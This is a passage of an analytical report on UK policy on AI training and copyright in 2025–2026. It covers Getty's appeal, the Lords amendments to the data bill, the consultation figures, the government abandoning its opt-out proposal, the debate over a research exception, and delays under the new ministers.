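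The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. The law firm Mills & Reeve had expected two main questions: whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. If Getty wins on the first, the Association's argument becomes much stronger, because a publisher would no longer need to find its text inside the model. On the second, the firm thought British judges might be interested in a Munich court's ruling that OpenAI had infringed copyright by training its models on songs, although the ruling does not bind them.

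Getty's experience also shows the limits of disclosure. After the judgment, it urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules to prevent costly legal battles, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. Yet Getty lost its UK copyright claim even though, by its account, the court had found that Stability used its works for training in the United States. A list of training data can prove that a developer copied a book, but it doesn't make the copying illegal in the UK. *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) put each side's spending on the case at more than £7 million by December 2025, which very few publishers could afford.

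Parliament could settle the matter by requiring any company that offers a model in the UK to follow UK copyright rules, wherever it trained the model. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the Lords committee recommended a licensing-first approach in March 2026, with more detailed disclosure than the EU requires. The Music Publishers Association's *MPA Welcomes House of Lords Committee Report Supporting Creator Licensing for AI* says the committee called training abroad the "elephant in the room" and wanted AI services in the UK to follow UK rules.

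Developers might respond by keeping their best models out of the UK, as the Intellectual Property Office had warned. The government said in March 2026 that any new enforcement measures must leave the UK able to get the latest technology. Newton-Rex was willing to take the risk, and told the Lords he was "perfectly fine" with putting off companies that had stolen people's work. That position is harder for a minister to take than for a campaigner, because hospitals, universities and publishers themselves use these models.

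Strict rules might also drive away investment. Sinclair said a study his association had commissioned estimated that a TDM exception would be worth £1 billion to £2 billion a year in UK AI investment. The government, however, said it did not know whether copyright reform would attract significant investment. Conway had already accepted that Britain could not catch up with the largest American technology firms. He thought it should aim instead to be a "content superpower", selling them the material they need.

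American law may also become less favourable to developers. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect copyright owners to try to use its reasoning in generative AI cases.

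## How the government dropped the opt-out and what remains undecided

While the consultation was still open, ministers were also trying to pass a data bill. Opponents of Option 3 used the bill to take their case to Parliament, and the compromise that ended the parliamentary dispute set a legal deadline for the government to state its position.

### From a silent album to a legal deadline

On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, newspapers across the UK ran the same front page with the slogan "Make It Fair". More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released an album of silent recordings from empty studios, whose track titles spelled out a demand that the government not legalise "music theft". The Publishers Association had been making a similar case for months, and now had allies much better known than any publisher.

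On 28 January, the House of Lords had already voted by 145 to 126 to add copyright rules for AI to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mostly with subjects such as digital identity and data sharing. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent peer, proposed the amendments. They would have made AI developers with links to the UK follow UK copyright law wherever they trained their models, and disclose what their crawlers collected. This was most of what the Association wanted, including a way to deal with training abroad.

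Ministers removed the amendments in the House of Commons, arguing that Parliament should not act before they had studied the consultation responses. In May Kidron proposed a narrower amendment on transparency, which the Lords passed by 272 votes to 125. The Commons rejected that too. The bill went back and forth between the two Houses until 11 June, when the Lords gave way, and it became law eight days later.

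The Act did not require developers to disclose anything. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes two government reporting duties that peers obtained in a compromise over transparency. Section 135 required the government to assess the economic impact of the consultation's four options. Section 136 required it to report on how developers use copyright works, covering access to data, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Ministers had to publish both within nine months, by March 2026, and issue a progress statement before then, but they did not have to change the law.

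### The months before the decision

The government published its progress statement, which included a first count of the consultation responses, on 15 December 2025. According to Westminster Brief, Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, later told MPs that two departments had also held technical working groups on copyright and AI.

On 6 March 2026, twelve days before the government's deadline, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) published the results of its own inquiry. Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* quotes the committee's warning that generative AI "poses substantial material risks to the work and livelihoods of individual creators". The committee advised against a new exception with an opt-out. It called for a licensing-first approach, in which developers would still need permission and would pay for licences, and for a legal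 duty to disclose training data.

techUK (2026), the technology trade body, disagreed with the recommendations. It thought more clarity about how to encourage text and data mining would help attract investment in developing AI and adapting it for particular uses.

The committee's report supported the Association on nearly every point, but it did not bind the government. On the day the report came out, the Financial Times reported that ministers planned to delay a decision on reform until 2027. When Out-Law, a legal news service, asked the government to confirm this, a spokesperson did not answer directly.

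### How to read the consultation numbers

The UK government reported on 18 March that it had received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. Of these respondents, 81 per cent preferred Option 1, which would require a licence for AI training in all cases. Another 10 per cent wanted no change, and only 3 per cent chose Option 3, the government's proposal. More than 90 per cent agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material.

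The December statement had put support for Option 1 at 88 per cent and support for no change at 7 per cent. The figures changed because officials had at first counted only the preferences in the online survey, and for the March report they also tried to record those in the emails. The fall in support for Option 1 implies that a much smaller share of the people who emailed chose it, perhaps because many of them did not pick an option by number. The figure of over 90 per cent for disclosure still covers only the online survey.

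These percentages do not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part and were not a sample of the population. Most were creators or worked in the creative industries. Many copied or adapted template answers that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each one as a separate response. An author who sent in a template may well have believed every word of it. But the percentages also reflect how well each side organised, since a campaign could have raised them by reaching more authors without adding an argument.

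The gap between 81 and 10 per cent also exaggerates how much supporters of Option 1 and supporters of no change disagreed. Many supporters of Option 1 mainly wanted transparency duties added to existing law, and both groups generally agreed that developers should have to ask permission and buy licences.

Technology firms and creative bodies both favoured greater transparency, but they disagreed about how much detail developers should disclose. The firms wanted general descriptions that the industry would draw up itself, while many creative bodies wanted to be able to identify individual works. Some respondents proposed a compromise in which developers would publish a list of their datasets, and a rights holder who suspected a breach could then request details of particular works, much as people can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. Developers would not have to publish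 a list of every work, but they would still need records good enough to answer the requests.

The survey showed that very few respondents supported Option 3. Creators thought the opt-out would fail, while several large AI developers thought it would work so well that the exception would be useless. Whatever the exact percentages, the compromise was hard for ministers to defend because neither side wanted it.

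### What ministers decided

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced the change in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). She acknowledged that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out and said the government "no longer has a preferred option". Her department's report set out what would happen to each part of the original plan.

- **The opt-out exception.** It is no longer the government's preferred way forward.
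- **The broad exception without an opt-out.** The government will not take it forward "at this time".
- **Models trained abroad.** The government will not change copyright law to cover them for now, and will leave the courts to settle how existing law applies.
- **Transparency.** Officials will work with industry and experts on best practice, which may inform legislation later.
- **Licensing.** The government will watch the market but not intervene in it.

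Ministers said only that they no longer preferred Option 3, whereas the Lords committee had wanted them to reject a new exception. Fairhurst said the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see what happened in the courts, the economy and other countries.

The government did propose one change to copyright law. It said it should remove the protection for works that a computer generates without a human author, unless evidence emerged that the protection was valuable. Penguin Random House UK had asked for the same change. But the government set no date for it, and in May confirmed that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*.

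The government said it dropped its preference for an opt-out because of strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and the speed at which AI and the law in other countries were changing. Officials did not know whether copyright reform would bring significant AI investment to the UK, or how much the country would gain if it did. They were also unsure how an exception would affect licence sales, since most training would probably still happen in the countries with the most permissive rules. Those rules were in dispute too, with more than 70 copyright cases reportedly begun in the United States.

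The economic impact assessment could not fill these gaps. In *Publishing*, a written answer to a parliamentary question in November 2025, Murray (2025) had promised that it would cover each option's effect on copyright owners and AI developers, including the publishing sector. When it appeared, fifteen months after the government proposed the exception, officials admitted that they could not put money values on the options, so they could not say whether the exception would leave the country richer or poorer. To value Option 3, they would have needed to know how many owners would reserve their works, how many licences developers would stop buying, and how many developers would move their training to Britain.

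This supports one of Conway's first objections, that the plan was "unevidenced". It helps his own programme less, because the government was equally cautious about Option 1. Officials thought that making foreign-trained models comply with UK copyright law might produce more licences, but they could not put a value on the risk of losing some of those models either.

The problem with waiting for better evidence is that developers publish little of what they know about which works they have used and what they have paid for them. Voluntary best practice lets developers choose what to reveal, whereas a disclosure law would have produced some of the missing facts, at least about which works they use.

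Publishers' reactions differed. ALPSP (2026), which represents scholarly and professional publishers, welcomed a "detailed and balanced analysis" and fully supported the promise that any reform would be based on evidence. Conway was pleased that the government had abandoned its preferred exception and was paying attention to transparency, and he would keep pressing for a transparency law. He was less receptive to the idea of studying other exceptions.

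### The dispute over science and research

The most popular alternative in the consultation was a focused exception, which would allow text and data mining only for certain purposes. The government described one version for science and research and another for public-interest uses, such as software that finds harmful content online. It took no decision on either and said it would gather more evidence.

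The case for a research exception starts with section 29A, which covers only non-commercial research. Suppose a small biotechnology company subscribes to medical journals and wants a program to search thousands of articles for proteins linked to a disease. Its scientists can read every article, but the company needs a further licence before the program can copy them, while a university team doing the same work without a commercial purpose does not. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life-sciences businesses, told the government that a company that has lawfully acquired information should be as free to analyse it with software as to have its staff read it. It said uncertainty about the terms for using datasets could particularly affect small and medium-sized firms, which make up three-quarters of its members.

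Researchers also objected to the line between commercial and non-commercial work. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wanted the exception to cover public-private partnerships, knowledge transfer from universities, and the checking of results. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested that reform should support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than the production of "look-alike essays … and images". CREATe similarly proposed that research should need no licence until a product reaches the market.

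In line with this reasoning, the government outlined an exception that would let researchers copy works to build or use analytical tools, but would not let anyone train a general-purpose model or one that generates competing books or music. It would apply only to works the user had lawful access to, and the law could make clear that pirated copies do not qualify. Scientists could use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find and cite passages in papers they already had access to, but the exception would probably not cover AI summaries of the news. Officials expected this exception to reduce licensing income less than the others would.

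In a statement reproduced by the International Publishers Association, Conway said the government must rule out alternative exceptions, including those for science and research, because they could be "even more damaging than the copyright exception initially proposed". He called them unjustifiable when a licensing market already existed and was growing. News publishers also objected. Owen Meredith, the News Media Association's chief executive, warned of exceptions that "could be even more harmful", according to InPublishing's *News Media Association response to Government statement on AI and Copyright*.

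The government's sketch of a narrow research exception could do more damage to academic publishers than the broader Option 3, because research is their market. The biotechnology company in the example is the kind of customer that buys a commercial mining licence. Option 3 would have let the publisher reserve its journals and go on selling those licences. The research exception has no opt-out, so the publisher could control access to the journals but could not forbid the mining. A publisher of novels would probably not be worse off than under Option 3, since the sketch excludes models that might compete with novels.

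How much a publisher would lose depends on details that the government has not settled. The publisher could raise its subscription price to include mining, as RELX could have done under Option 3. It is also uncertain whether contracts could override a new exception. Publishers cannot enforce contract terms that would prevent the mining Section 29A allows, and a new exception with the same rule would weaken a publisher's bargaining power more than one that let contracts prevail.

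A company might train a model on journal articles for research, find that it works, and start to sell it. RELX had already asked for guidance clarifying that, under the existing exception, a developer needs licences from the copyright owners before it commercialises such a model. Without such a rule, companies could use a research exception to carry out the first stage of commercial AI development for free.

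Conway's argument from the market is weaker. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions about it. That shows publishers are willing to sell, but not that a small laboratory can afford to negotiate with every publisher whose articles it needs, which is the difficulty a research exception would address. The Association would have a stronger reply if it could show what small science companies now pay for mining licences and how long it takes to get them.

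### New ministers and missed dates

Kendall had promised four things: a summer consultation on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or likeness; a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn; a review of how creators can control their works online; and a working group on licensing for independent creators. The review mattered most to the Association because it would include input transparency, but Kendall gave no date for the review.

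In May the government replied to the Lords committee and confirmed its March position. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed this and said a broad exception with an opt-out would have been unworkable and unfair to individual rights holders, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). She added that the government now needed to create the right conditions for the licensing market.

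By July Andy Burnham was prime minister, and his administration had disbanded the science and technology department that had led on copyright and AI (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Kanishka Narayan became AI minister, attending Cabinet and working across the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. The announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to the World IP Review headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. Murray remained minister for the creative industries, in the culture department.

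Conway appears to have last commented publicly on the dispute on 22 July, the day a US federal court approved a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI developer Anthropic and the authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate collections. Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*, reports that the deal valued each eligible book at roughly $3,000 before legal fees, split equally between authors and publishers. Bloomsbury had more than 14,000 titles on the list of eligible books, which would come to about $42 million before fees, half of it for authors.

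Conway called the settlement a win for rights holders with copyright registered in the United States. He hoped it would signal to developers everywhere "that they must obtain permission and license works for AI training", and he urged ministers to bring in stronger rules. The case does not go as far as he suggested. The American court had found that training on the books was fair use but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic paid over the piracy. A developer could conclude that it should buy one copy of each book and train on that without a licence.

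*Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition started by Phelan, called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. It passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response. The new business and science department replied on 27 August, leaving the position Kendall had set out in March unchanged. It said officials were considering what information would be useful to creators, what developers could reasonably provide, and whether there should be a legal duty to disclose.

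In June the Conservative MP Damian Hinds, working with the News Media Association, introduced a smaller measure, a bill to make bots that visit UK websites declare who operates them and why they want the content. In October the bosses of eight national newspapers, including the Guardian and the Sun, asked Burnham to support it (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). The bill was due for its second reading on 16 October, but such bills rarely become law without government help. It would help book publishers less than newspapers that run their own websites, because it would not reveal what developers had already copied or what they had taken from a bookshop's site or a pirate dataset.

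On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray asking which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would launch the digital replicas consultation it had promised for the summer, whether the labelling report would still come out in the autumn, and when ministers would publish the review of creators' control over their works. She asked for answers by 30 October. As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have published a reply.
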